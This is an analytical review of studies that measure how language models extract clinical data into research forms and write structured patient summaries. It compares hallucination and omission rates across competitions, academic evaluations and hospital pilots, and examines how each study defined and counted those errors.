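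On these notes, the warning probably prevented more invented values than it caused false placeholders. This is somewhat reassuring about "do not guess" instructions, but less than it seems, because the ordinary prompt already told the model to answer "unknown" if it was not sure. The comparison is therefore between a mild warning and a strong one. Nearly all the fields are also empty, so a large fall in invented values could easily hide a modest rise in false placeholders.

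### The CRF Filling 2026 competition

The competition announced by CL4Health, a workshop on language processing for patients' health, used notes from the same Turin hospital and a 134-item form for breathless patients. CL4Health gave teams ten annotated notes as examples and 80 more for development, and withheld the answers for 200 test notes. Professional translators had translated the notes into English, and teams could enter in Italian or English. Entries were scored by macro-F1, so a blank form would score poorly. Seven teams were on the programme of CL4Health (2026) in May, with approaches such as rewriting the notes before extraction and combining several models.

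The best of the 32 submissions scored 0.68, according to *sebis at CRF Filling 2026* (Sommer, Till and Matthes, 2026). MedGemma scored 0.702 on the larger corpus, but the notes and the form were different, so the lower score does not necessarily mean worse performance.

Sommer and colleagues came 17th with a score of 0.55, using MedGemma on their own computers. For each item, they first asked the model whether the note contained information about it. If the model output "n", their program recorded "unknown". If it output "y", they asked for the value in a separate prompt. They tested this presence check with and without ten worked examples per item.

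| Version | Right values | Wrongly filled | Missed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 7% | 92% | 0.3% | 0.33 |
| Presence check | 26% | 66% | 8% | 0.42 |
| Worked examples | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.57 |
| Both | 41% | 45% | 15% | 0.60 |

Sommer and colleagues label the middle columns as true positive, false positive and false negative rates. But each row adds up to 100% apart from rounding, so the figures are evidently shares of the three outcomes combined. On that reading, the model given the plain question found 96% of the recorded values, but only 7% of the values it entered were right. Sommer and colleagues call this version "overly conservative", but their figures suggest that it entered values too readily.

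The presence check reduced the overfilling, but it also lowered the share of recorded values that the model found, from 96% to 77% without worked examples and from 81% to 73% with them. When the model answers "n" by mistake, the program never requests the value. The prompt's wording may add to these misses. It tells the model to answer "y" if information is present and "n" if it is absent, and a model could easily answer "n" to "denies chest pain", although a denial is information. Sommer and colleagues mention the difficulty of telling a ruled-out finding from a missing one, which is also where the results from Murin's prompts differed most.

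Their internal test is also fairly weak evidence, because the test and the worked examples both come from the same ten notes, which make up the official training set. The test may therefore overstate how much the examples helped. The final system scored somewhat lower on the hidden notes (0.55) than on the internal ones (0.60).

In *LLM StructCore* (Zabolotnii, 2026), a model writes a short summary of the note under nine headings, such as vital signs, problems and medications, and a conventional program with fixed rules turns the summary into the 134 answers. The program records "unknown" for anything it cannot find in the summary. Of these systems, this one is closest to a hospital's summary tool, because its first output is a structured summary. With Mistral Large 3, the system scored 0.63 on the test notes.

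For the 80 English development notes, Zabolotnii reports the counts missing from the Turin pilot. The system entered 236 correct values and 170 values where the clinicians had "unknown", and it wrote "unknown" 128 times where they had a value. Per note, that is about three correct values, two invented ones and 1.6 wrong "unknown" entries. Even with a large model and a checklist of items to look for, the system wrote "unknown" for about a third of the values in the reference standard (128 of 364).

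These rates are approximate. Zabolotnii's definitions exclude from the counts any field where the system and the clinicians gave different values. Zabolotnii also reports a median of about 12 filled fields per note, but the counts imply an average of 4.6. Either many fields had conflicting values or one of the figures is wrong.

Some of the rules delete doubtful entries. For example, the program accepts active cancer only if the summary contains both a cancer term and a sign of current disease, such as chemotherapy, so "family history of cancer" no longer produces a "yes". For the four items with such rules, invented values fell from 46 to 14. Zabolotnii writes that these rules deleted no correct values but gives no count of false placeholders before and after. Other rules introduce errors. One infers cardiovascular disease from the patient's drugs, and in the Italian notes that item had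 13 invented values.

The program cannot recover a fact that the model left out of its summary. The worst case was a foreign body in the airways, which had 11 false placeholders in the Italian notes because the summaries never mentioned it. Zabolotnii attributes more than 85% of all errors to such omissions, but the English counts include more invented values than missed ones. The description makes the system sound more cautious than its results show it to be, as in the Turin pilot and the sebis paper.

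Zabolotnii also tried to reduce omissions by giving the model several overlapping pieces of each note. This produced 12 to 18 more correct values and 8 to 15 more invented ones. Zabolotnii calls that a good trade, and it improved the competition score, but a doctor might disagree, depending on which values were correct and which were invented.

### A form that is mostly full

The results look quite different when most fields have a value. Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, used German notes on 100 men who had radiotherapy for prostate cancer in Tübingen. The form has 61 items, including tumour stage, PSA blood test results and assessment dates. The model was again a small Llama from 2024. The researchers developed the prompts on 90 patients and tested them on the other ten. For those ten, one person entered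 the reference values and a medical physicist checked them.

On the test patients, 83.8% of the model's answers matched the reference standard. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the 395 fields the study could compare.

| Reference standard | Model's answer | Share | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value | The same value | 79.0% | 312 |
| "Unknown" | "Unknown" | 4.8% | 19 |
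| A value | A different value | 8.6% | 34 |
| "Unknown" | A value | 3.0% | 12 |
| Empty | A value | 2.5% | 10 |
| A value | "Unknown" | 2.0% | 8 |

False placeholders were rare, at eight of the 354 fields that had a value. The model invented values for 22 of the 41 fields that had no reference value. These make up only 5.5% of all fields because so few fields were empty. The Turin test had the opposite problem, since its many empty fields made a model that found nothing look accurate.

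Nachbar and colleagues attribute most of these added values to confusion between clinical stage, which doctors estimate from examinations and scans, and pathological stage, which is based on tissue removed in surgery. These values have a source in the notes, so "distorted" would describe them better than "invented". A larger Llama model did no better, matching the annotations on only 80% of the test fields, partly because it filled in more of the empty ones.

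Many of the errors were in dates. The model's date of diagnosis matched the reference standard for five of the ten test patients. For one patient, the reference date was 1 December 2019 but the model gave "12–19–2019", probably because the note had "12/19" for December 2019. Another of its answers was 1 January 1901, evidently the default for a missing date. Such a placeholder is dangerous outside a research database, because software will accept it as a real date.

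Exact-match scoring counts a diagnosis date that is a few days out the same as one that is ten months out, although an error of a few days may not matter to a doctor. Nachbar and colleagues therefore also recorded which wrong dates fell within 14 days of the reference date. Ferrazzi and colleagues also matched answers strictly, and their best model, given no examples, scored 67.3% in English and 59.7% in Italian. Some of the answers they marked wrong may have been correct but worded differently.

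### Values that the clinicians missed

The people who fill in these forms also make mistakes. When the medical physicist in Tübingen checked the routine data for the ten test patients, about 7.5% of the values needed correcting. That figure includes fields that staff had wrongly left empty as well as wrong values, so it is fairer to compare it with all of the model's mismatches (16.2%) than with its conflicting values alone (8.6%).

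Staff had often overlooked the date of a patient's first ECOG score, a rating of how well a patient copes with daily life. In the development data, the model gave this date for 24 patients who had none in the database. Scoring against the database would count all 24 dates as invented. Nachbar and colleagues checked the notes and found a date for 23 of these patients. The model had 14 of those dates right and nine wrong. The date it gave for the remaining patient had no source in the notes.

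The same problem could affect the Turin scores, because an item there counts as "unknown" whenever a clinician marks nothing. If a clinician overlooks a value and a model finds it, the scorer counts it as invented. If the annotators missed one recorded value in five, the notes would contain about 6.1 values each instead of 4.9, and a perfect model would appear to invent 1.2 values per note. That could not explain the eight invented values per note in the Turin pilot, but it could explain much of Zabolotnii's two. Labruna and colleagues have not yet reported how often their annotators agreed, though the project's protocol specifies a kappa above 0.75.

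Other disagreements are about what an item means. Zabolotnii found that "PMH: HF" (a history of heart failure) in a summary often led to a "yes" where the clinicians had "unknown". The clinicians may have wanted evidence of heart failure during the present visit, or they may have missed the mention. The score is the same in either case, but the difference matters a good deal to a doctor.

### From research forms to patient summaries

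A research form requires less detail than a patient summary. For some tests, the Turin form records only whether the value was measured, so a model that misread a potassium of 5.9 as 4.1 could still fill in that item correctly. Most other items have a short list of permitted answers, and more than half of those in Labruna's form are yes-or-no questions. Such items do not test whether a model can copy a dose correctly or give a complete medication list.

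The notes are also short, and to protect privacy, the Turin dataset contains no codes that could connect notes about the same patient. A model therefore never has to search a long record or choose between an old note and a new one. Kaczmarek and colleagues found conflicting values for the same item in only about 0.8% of notes, usually because the patient's condition had changed. They expect many more conflicts once researchers can link the notes, and such conflicts are routine in hospital records.

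## Clinicians' reviews of problem lists, medications and test results

Problem lists and medication lists, unlike research forms, can be any length, and doctors word the same entry in many ways. Researchers therefore usually have clinicians compare the summary with the source notes and mark what is wrong or missing. This catches errors that many form-filling tests cannot, such as a stopped drug listed as current or a suspected diagnosis listed as confirmed. It is also slow, so samples are small, and most of the reviews described here cover models from 2023 and 2024. Their error rates are out of date, but the kinds of error they found are still relevant because clinical notes are as hard to interpret as they were then.

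### Diagnoses and problems

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested discharge summaries that GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) wrote for 100 patients of a San Francisco emergency department. Each summary was based on a single doctor's note, typically about 800 words long, and two emergency medicine residents compared the summary with the note. The summaries were prose, but the residents checked them by type of information, such as past illnesses, allergies, test results and the plan.

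Few of the errors were wrong diagnoses. One summary attributed a headache to changes after surgery, which the note did not mention. Another gave a "likely" cause although the note had no final diagnosis, and a third left out the diagnosis that the doctor had picked from several candidates. Only one summary described past illnesses incorrectly, compared with ten by the older GPT-3.5. But four summaries left out something important from the patient's history, in one case a known blood clot in the lung.

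Some summaries named a problem but left out its severity. One did not mention that a patient was too dizzy to walk. Another did not mention that a patient's chest pain, unlike before, had become constant. A problem list with the entry "dizziness" for the first patient or "chest pain" for the second would still look complete.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested whether models turn a suspicion into a fact, as the invented summary did with pneumonia. They used 300 hospital stays from an older intensive-care database. One model, Qwen3.8, added to one of the notes a "possible" diagnosis that the record did not support. A second model then wrote the hospital course, the part of a discharge letter that describes the stay. When Gemma 4, a Google model from 2026, wrote it, the planted diagnosis reached the summary in 25% of cases if it often accompanies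 the patient's main illness and in 16% if it rarely does. For five other models, the figures ranged from 3% to 31%. However, the models almost always kept "possible" or a similar word, and they stated the diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases.

That is reassuring for prose, where "possible pneumonia" fits easily into a sentence. It may not hold for a problem list whose schema accepts only a disease name or code, because the model then has no way to mark the diagnosis as uncertain.

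A reviewer who compared these summaries with the notes would also find nothing wrong, because the planted diagnosis is in the notes. A clinician who looked at 24 of the cases judged 14 of the planted diagnoses to be unwarranted. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Apart from this small check, a language model did the scoring, though it agreed with the clinician on 22 of the 24 cases. If an AI tool drafted the notes, a summary tool may well repeat its mistakes.

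Giving every problem a status can help keep suspected and past problems apart from current diagnoses. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tried this with GPT-4 (again the June 2023 version), which wrote notes from transcripts of 25 mock consultations with a family doctor. One of their prompts told the model to label each problem as active, suspected, confirmed, past or unknown. The notes written with this prompt had one hallucination serious enough to affect care, down from four with an earlier prompt, and ten equally serious omissions, down from 24. But the new prompt also told the model to include all important negative findings and always record whether the patient had drug allergies, so the improvement may have come from those instructions instead.

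There is less evidence about resolved problems that remain listed as current. *Current state of electronic problems lists in primary care*, a review of research on these lists, includes 24 studies of software that helps to generate them. Most of this software infers problems from notes or billing data and suggests additions. The review classes the removal of resolved problems separately, with the updating and checking that clinicians do, often with the help of alerts. A tool that is good at finding undocumented diabetes could therefore still leave a pneumonia from 2019 on the list.

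### Medications

Notes usually state drug names and doses explicitly, which should make a medication list easier to write than a problem list. But patients start, stop and change drugs, and a long record contains every version of the list.

*Information Extraction and Summarization for Neurovascular Consultations with GPT-4o* (Indrakanti, Heierle and colleagues, 2025) reports real errors like the one about stopped lisinopril in the invented summary. The study tested structured summaries at a hospital in Basel that treats aneurysms, weak spots in blood vessels of the brain. GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) read each patient's earlier scan reports, consultation notes and treatment reports, and filled in a template that the clinicians had designed. In the summaries for 70 patients, it twice put a drug under current medications when a report had listed it as "to be stopped".

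The precision for medications was 96%, but most patients probably had no stopped drug for the model to get wrong. The share of stop instructions that the model missed would be more useful, but Indrakanti and colleagues do not report how many stop instructions there were. If only five patients had one, the model failed on two of the five, or 40%.

*Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026) reports a broader comparison. In 2025, 31 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors, each reviewed GPT-4o's summaries of 30 altered versions of real Dutch discharge letters. They answered 33 questions about the content of each summary, and the table shows how their answers were divided for three of the sections.

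| Section | Correct | Information missing | Irrelevant detail | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 83.7% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Investigations | 74.1% | 22.9% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Medication | 67.8% | 18.1% | 6.3% | 7.8% |

The medication section had the most hallucinations, but few were invented drugs. Most concerned whether a drug had been started, stopped or changed. In one letter, vitamin D was on the medication list at admission but not at discharge, and the model labelled it "unchanged". A doctor may have stopped it, or staff may not have written it down again. Reviewers disagreed about whether the label was a hallucination, and they disagreed more about medication than about any other section.

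Doctors and pharmacists work out what happened to a drug like the vitamin D during medication reconciliation, when they compare a patient's drug lists from different times and settle every difference. They can phone the patient or the family doctor, but a model has only the letter, so "not stated" would have been the right answer if the schema allowed it.

Earlier reviews found similar confusion about timing. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, a 2024 test on intensive-care records, GPT-4 wrote that drugs for blood pressure support and sedation were to be stopped after the patient left intensive care. One reviewer complained that a summary implied the patient was still on blood pressure support at discharge. In San Francisco, GPT-4 misreported a painkiller that a doctor had ordered but the patient never received. Three of the summaries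 there included an instruction to continue medications as prescribed, which was not in the notes. Others left out antibiotics or oestrogen that the patient was taking, and two did not mention allergies.

Doctors seem to trust summaries less for some of these questions. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) gave eight doctors structured summaries of heart failure patients' records, again written by the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, along with access to the full records. The doctors relied on the summary alone for 83% of answers about heart procedures, but for only 52% of those about the dose of diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) and 28% of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes lisinopril. Verma and colleagues suggest that doctors can easily confirm something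 that is in a summary, but find it harder to trust that something missing from the summary is also missing from the record. That caution seems justified, given how often reviewers in the other studies found omissions.

### Test results and procedures

The models omitted information about test results more often than they invented it. In Deschepper's review, 23% of answers about investigations had missing information, while hallucinations made up less than 1%. In San Francisco, 20% of the summaries omitted findings from the physical examination, and eight omissions concerned scans or X-rays. Reversed results were rarer but more dangerous. One summary reported an abnormal pelvic scan as normal. Another reported a positive result for a bedside test used in dizzy patients, when the result in the note was negative.

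In the Basel summaries, GPT-4o sometimes chose the wrong value when a patient had many results for the same item. It gave the wrong aneurysm size in four of 78 cases and the wrong date of first diagnosis in three of 75, usually because it took the value from an older or otherwise less suitable report. It made no errors about where an aneurysm was or whether it had burst, which seldom change from one report to the next. The summaries cited a source for nearly every entry, so the clinicians could see which report a size came from.

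The model also listed five aneurysms for a patient who had four. It counted one aneurysm twice because some reports placed it in the "pericallosal artery" and others in the "A2/3 segment" of the anterior cerebral artery. The A3 segment is the pericallosal artery. The same error could occur in any list compiled from several notes, for example when one note uses a drug's brand name and another uses its chemical name.

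*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues, 2025) covers summaries of thrombectomy reports. In a thrombectomy, a doctor passes a catheter into a blocked artery in the brain and removes the clot. The researchers trained small models from 2024 on 1,900 reports from a Berlin hospital and tested them on 100 others. Radiologists reviewed the summaries from the best four models: Llama 3.1, Mistral, BioMistral and Gemma 2. The main problem was getting sides, vessels and counts right. The table gives ranges from the lowest to the highest of the four models.

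| Item | Summaries that mention it | Fully correct when mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel reopened | 71–84% | 59–64% |
| Side of the body | 54–64% | 70–79% |
| Number of catheter passes | 38–56% | 41–76% |

Between 23% and 25% of each model's summaries contained what Eminovic and colleagues call hallucinations. The most common error was giving the wrong side (51 instances across the four models), followed by the wrong vessel (35). Many of these are distorted entries, because the report described a vessel on one side and the model changed the side or the vessel.

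Gemma mentioned the number of passes in 56 summaries and got 23 right, while Mistral mentioned it in 38 and got 29 right. The reports did not always state the number, so Gemma probably guessed more often. A schema that required the number would push every model to do the same.

One report described bleeding during the procedure that stopped by itself. All four models' summaries omitted it and stated that there had been no complications. A required "complications" field could easily produce the same error if the model wrote "none" whenever it found nothing.

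These models were small even for 2024, and the researchers had compressed them to save memory. A hospital that uses a current large model should therefore not expect one summary in four to have such an error. It should still check separately whether summaries confuse left and right, because swapping the two words would hardly change the score on a test that weights every word equally.

### One model on synthetic and real letters

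Clinicians' time is expensive, so developers often test their models on synthetic letters, for which they already know the right answers. Eryılmaz, Arzideh and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models*, used both synthetic letters and clinicians' reviews. They generated 75,000 artificial discharge letters from the coded records of 41,175 cancer patients in Essen, using the model Qwen3 to write the narrative parts. They trained the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma on 90% of the letters and tested it on the rest. Three dermatologists and a medical student then checked the trained model's output for 30 real letters from various departments.

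| Type of entry | Synthetic letters (F1) | Real letters (entries correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values | 0.999 | 97.9% |
| Medications | 0.999 or higher for names and doses, 0.94 for drug codes | 93.0% |
| Tumour details | 0.99 | 86.1% |
| Diagnoses | 0.88 for the code's category, 0.84 for the full code | 78.9% |
| Procedures | 0.90 for descriptions, 0.63 for codes | 61.3% |

Scores for medications, laboratory values and tumour details were close to perfect on the synthetic letters, and all three were lower on real letters. This is probably partly because the synthetic test letters came from the same generator as the training letters. For instance, the medication tables in the synthetic test letters used one of six fixed layouts, whereas doctors' formatting varies more.

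But the two columns also measure different things. On the real letters, a medication counted as correct only if the name, dose and code were all right. If errors in the three parts were independent, multiplying the separate synthetic scores would give about 0.94 for a complete entry (roughly 1.00 × 1.00 × 0.94), close to the 93.0% on real letters. So most of the apparent drop for medications could come from drug codes, which doctors seldom read. A wrong code matters more if prescribing software uses it to check for interactions.

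The same reasoning explains much of the low figure for procedures. German procedure codes combine the body part, side, technique and route of access, and the model was already poor at them on synthetic letters. The drop for tumour details is harder to explain this way, though those entries may also have several parts each.

The figures for real letters also seem to exclude information that the models missed, because the reviewers judged the entries each model had extracted. For medications mentioned in running text, MedGemma got 17 of its 19 entries right (89.5%). Qwen3, tested on the same letters without special training, got 26 of 97 right (26.8%). MedGemma's percentage was far higher, but Qwen3 may have found more of the drugs. Some of Qwen3's entries were repeats, so the true difference is unclear. The reviewers noticed that MedGemma tended to leave fields out in uncertain cases. A hospital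 would need to know how many drugs were in the 30 letters and how many of them each model found.

### Turning a rate per sentence into a rate per summary

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The lowest figure comes from Asgari and colleagues, who also found an omission rate of 3.45%. Williams and colleagues found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries and omissions in 47%. Both teams used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the difference in their results cannot be due to one team using a better model.

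Most of it is a matter of what they counted. The 42% is a share of summaries, and the 1.47% is a share of sentences. Asgari and colleagues reviewed 450 notes with 12,999 sentences in total, or about 29 per note, and found hallucinations in 191 sentences. If a share *p* of sentences is wrong and errors occur independently, the chance that a note with *n* sentences has at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

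With *p* = 0.0147 and *n* = 29, this is 35%, so even a rate of 1.47% means that about one note in three contains a hallucination.

But errors cluster. The 450 notes came from 18 experiments with different prompts, and one experiment with 25 notes had 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Applying the formula separately to that experiment and to the rest gives about 31%. This is still lower than the 42% in San Francisco, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the published figures.

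The order of the two studies' omission rates reverses when they are put on the same basis, as in the table, which uses the error counts that Williams and colleagues list by category. The 3.45% is a share of the sentences in the consultation transcripts, which had about 110 sentences each, many of them presumably small talk. This works out to 3.8 omitted sentences per note.

| | Williams and colleagues | Asgari and colleagues |
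|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, as published | 42% of summaries | 1.47% of note sentences |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Omissions, as published | 47% of summaries | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Omissions per summary | 0.64 | 3.8 |

Summaries in both studies had about the same number of hallucinations, but the study with the lower published omission rate had about six times as many omissions per summary. Even this comparison is rough, because a single missing fact may span several sentences of conversation.

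The tasks also differed. Williams and colleagues had the model shorten a note that a doctor had already organised, while Asgari and colleagues had it write a note from a conversation. The San Francisco notes were real, but the software that removed identifying details from them sometimes removed clinical words too. GPT-4 guessed at some of the missing text, and these guesses account for 15 of the 48 hallucinations. A tool that reads the original notes would not have these gaps to fill.

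The teams also defined hallucination differently. Williams and colleagues counted an error as an inaccuracy if the note contained the right value and the model changed it. They found ten inaccuracies in addition to the 48 hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues counted any sentence without support in the transcript as a hallucination. Of the 191 they found, 56 were false negations, many of which contradicted something said in the consultation. Counting inaccuracies as hallucinations would raise the San Francisco figure to 0.58 per summary.

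Reviewers also have to decide whether to count reasonable inferences as errors. Many of the San Francisco hallucinations were standard advice, such as when to come back to the emergency department, and Williams and colleagues considered much of it appropriate for the patient. When they excluded this advice and the guesses about removed text, the share of summaries without errors rose from 33% to 47%. *Beyond Literal Summarization (2026)* argues that medical inference is not the same as fabrication and that strict definitions confuse the two. That is a fair point about a diagnosis that follows plainly from the test results, but a weaker defence of advice in a discharge summary, because the next doctor will assume that somebody gave it to the patient.

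The studies also used different reviewers. The San Francisco reviewers were emergency medicine residents, with a senior doctor to settle disagreements if necessary. Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors, assigned two to each note and had a senior clinician decide when they disagreed. They were testing prompts for their own product, which gave them an interest in finding a low error rate, though they published both good and bad results.

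The prompt made a larger difference than any of this. In the experiment with 54 hallucinations, the model broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them. In another, it filled in a JSON schema that required every field and used "[NOT MENTIONED]" as the placeholder. The first version of the JSON prompt led to four hallucinations and 191 omissions in 25 notes. After several revisions, there were three hallucinations and 54 omissions, none of them serious. This is encouraging for structured summaries because omissions fell without an increase in hallucinations. But the researchers measured the improvement on the same small set of consultations they had used to revise the prompts, so results on new consultations could be worse.

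The pooled error rate of 1.47% is therefore an average over good and bad prompts, and no single tool had that rate. The pool apparently also includes one experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes and another in which the model revised a deliberately flawed note.

Longer summaries can also have more hallucinations per summary. In the 2024 intensive-care test, GPT-4 had four hallucinations. ChatGPT and Llama 2 had none, but their summaries also contained fewer facts. A hospital that chose a tool by its hallucination rate per summary could pick the one that leaves out the most information.

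### How the reviewers graded harm

Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. By this standard, 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions were major. An individual hallucination was therefore more likely to lead to harm, as they conclude, but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. If the errors were spread evenly across the notes, a patient was more than three times as likely to be affected by a major omission as by a major hallucination.

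The team then graded the major errors on a scale, adapted from medical device certification, that runs from minor injury or inconvenience to the death of several patients. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, where a colleague may act on an instruction without reading the rest of the note.

Williams and colleagues had one senior emergency doctor score every GPT-4 error from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). The mean score was 0.57. Inaccuracies averaged 0.70, omissions 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42, so hallucinations were rated the least harmful, the reverse of Asgari and colleagues' result. Hallucinations probably scored low largely because many were standard advice, such as a reminder to see the family doctor, which rarely harms anyone even when the notes don't support it.

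A mean is also a poor guide to safety when most errors are trivial. Three of the 122 errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. Two were omissions: one summary left out an emergency alert for a possible stroke, and another left out a measurement of the pressure inside the eye. The worst, with a score of 6, was a hallucination. The software that removed identifying details had also deleted part of a patient's diagnosis, and GPT-4 filled the gap with vertigo "likely due to a stroke", although the patient had a migraine.

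## Errors found in tools that hospitals use

In the reviews described so far, clinicians compared each summary with its source notes. Few hospitals can do this for a tool that writes hundreds of summaries a week, so hospitals rely instead on comments from the doctors who use it and, increasingly, on a second program that checks its output. These findings reflect real records and working conditions, but an error rate is much harder to calculate from them.

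Most of the evidence comes from four American health systems. Mount Sinai in New York and UC San Diego evaluated tools from Epic, the leading supplier of hospital record systems, while Stanford and Duke built their own. Several of these tools write prose under headings or answer whatever a doctor asks, so their output is less structured than a form with fixed fields. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that users at Duke asked for fields, a form or a table in 19% of requests.

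### How much of the record reaches the model

Bodanki and colleagues evaluated an Epic tool across Mount Sinai's seven hospitals and posted a preprint in August 2026. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters and used an average of 5.8% of the available notes.

Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which is a little harsh. Hospital notes often repeat one another, and the latest progress note often contains most of what the earlier ones did, so a good selection of 6% could cover nearly everything a doctor needs for today's decisions. But an average does not show which notes the tool left out, and a selection is likely to miss notes like an old clinic letter about a penicillin reaction.

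The Epic tool that UC San Diego tested in 2024 ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output combined (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*). Doctors picked the notes they wanted from a list, and long notes soon used up this limit. One doctor complained that it had restricted a summary to two notes. Current models can take in far more text. Kahl and colleagues mention GPT-5.1, which accepts 400,000 tokens.

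A larger limit does not guarantee that the model receives the whole record, because long inputs cost money. Duke's tool, Scout, searches a patient's record and writes an answer with a citation for each statement. The median task cost $1.51 in model fees when users searched the whole record and $0.13 when they searched the last 30 days. In May 2026, users chose the whole-record option for 32% of tasks. Duke phased out that option between May and July and replaced it with a two-year window. Scout could now find the reaction described in the six-year-old penicillin letter only if a more recent document mentioned it.

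Stanford's ChatEHR, a chat window inside the record system, can process a patient's entire history by splitting it into parts. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) report in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that users first choose a time range and the types of data to include, and that only a third of sessions used every type. Whether a summary mentions an allergy can therefore depend on what data the doctor selected.

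### What doctors noticed

In the UC San Diego test, ten doctors (six from emergency medicine and four from primary care) tried the tool on recent patient records in August and September 2024, before the hospital introduced it. They rated 208 summaries, 133 positively, and commented in writing on 147. Two specialists in medical computing then sorted the comments by topic.

| Topic | Comments |
|---|---|
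| Accurate or relevant | 71 |
| Missing information | 46 |
| Technical limits, mainly on tokens | 27 |
| Formatting | 23 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
| Irrelevant information | 17 |
| Hallucination or error | 5 |
| Other (length, speed, repetition, bias) | 12 |

Some of the missing information was in notes that the model had received. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. Another omitted a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual syndrome, although the patient's medication for it had changed. The doctor who noticed this omission asked whether the model was biased against symptoms that affect women, but one case isn't enough to tell.

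In the most worrying of the five reported errors, the summary called a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) moderate, when the cardiology note called it severe. (Kahl and colleagues reverse the two terms in their discussion, but the doctor's comment is clear.) Patients with severe stenosis may need a new valve, while doctors usually just monitor moderate stenosis, so the error could delay treatment.

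Dividing the five comments by the 147 summaries (3.4%) does not give the hallucination rate, because the hospital encouraged doctors to comment but did not have them check every statement against the notes. The five comments cover only errors that someone noticed and decided to report. The 61 summaries without a comment may have had no errors, or the doctors may have been too busy to comment. The specialists' agreement on how to sort the comments (a kappa of 0.64) does not show how many errors went unreported, since the specialists classified what doctors wrote and did not look for errors in the summaries.

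The ratio of 46 omissions to 5 hallucinations is not much more reliable, because it depends on how easily doctors notice each kind of error. If they noticed half of the omissions, because they were looking for a particular fact, and only a tenth of the hallucinations, because those sounded plausible, the same comments would represent 92 omissions and 50 hallucinations. Kahl and colleagues conclude that omissions may be a larger threat than hallucinations, which fits clinicians' reviews in earlier studies. They also believe that omissions are harder to notice. If so, omissions outnumber hallucinations by even more than 46 to 5.

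Stanford asked for more specific feedback in a ten-week pilot that began in August 2025. *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (Stanford University, 2026) describes the tool, MedAgentBrief, which 11 doctors used on a 24-bed unit. Every night, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a summary of each patient's stay, with a one-line introduction, an overview and a structured entry for each diagnosis. The doctors received the drafts by email and could ignore them.

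They used the drafts for 219 of 384 discharges, or 57%. They also gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 of the drafts could have done no harm even if nobody had edited them, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. The other 11 received ratings of mild harm, most of which the doctors thought unlikely to occur. (The university's account gives 21 ratings of mild harm, but that would make 110 ratings for 100 drafts.)

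The draft rated moderately harmful mentioned a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral antibiotics to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Every statement in the draft was apparently true, but another doctor could easily have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. Two independent reviewers later decided the draft posed no risk, so even experienced doctors can disagree about how harmful a single sentence is.

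Most of the omissions were of three kinds, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The drafts left out plans for stable long-term conditions, did not fully convey doubts about a diagnosis, or mentioned something important without enough emphasis. The second kind is the most serious, because readers can mistake a suspected diagnosis, such as pneumonia, for a confirmed one.

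TechTarget also quotes the researchers' argument that doctors could identify these omissions when they reviewed the drafts. That is true but almost circular, because the count includes only omissions that doctors identified. No second reader in the pilot searched the notes for any that the doctors missed.

The 100 drafts were not a random sample either. Doctors commented on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't use. If they discarded the worst drafts without comment, the real error rates were higher. Even in a random sample of 100, finding no severe harm would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The unit's patients were also less seriously ill than those on a typical hospital ward, so their notes may have been easier to summarise.

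Doctors in the pilot also believed that the tool saved them more than ten minutes per discharge summary, but the record system's logs showed a saving of at most about three minutes, which was not statistically significant. (Their burnout scores did fall, perhaps because revising a draft is less tiring than writing one.) If doctors can misjudge their own time by that much, their impression that a summary is accurate deserves some doubt too.

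One of the doctors, April Liang, found the drafts most useful for complicated patients she met shortly before they went home. One draft mentioned an anaemia that she had not been fully aware of. But a doctor who has only just met a patient is also the least likely to notice what a draft leaves out.

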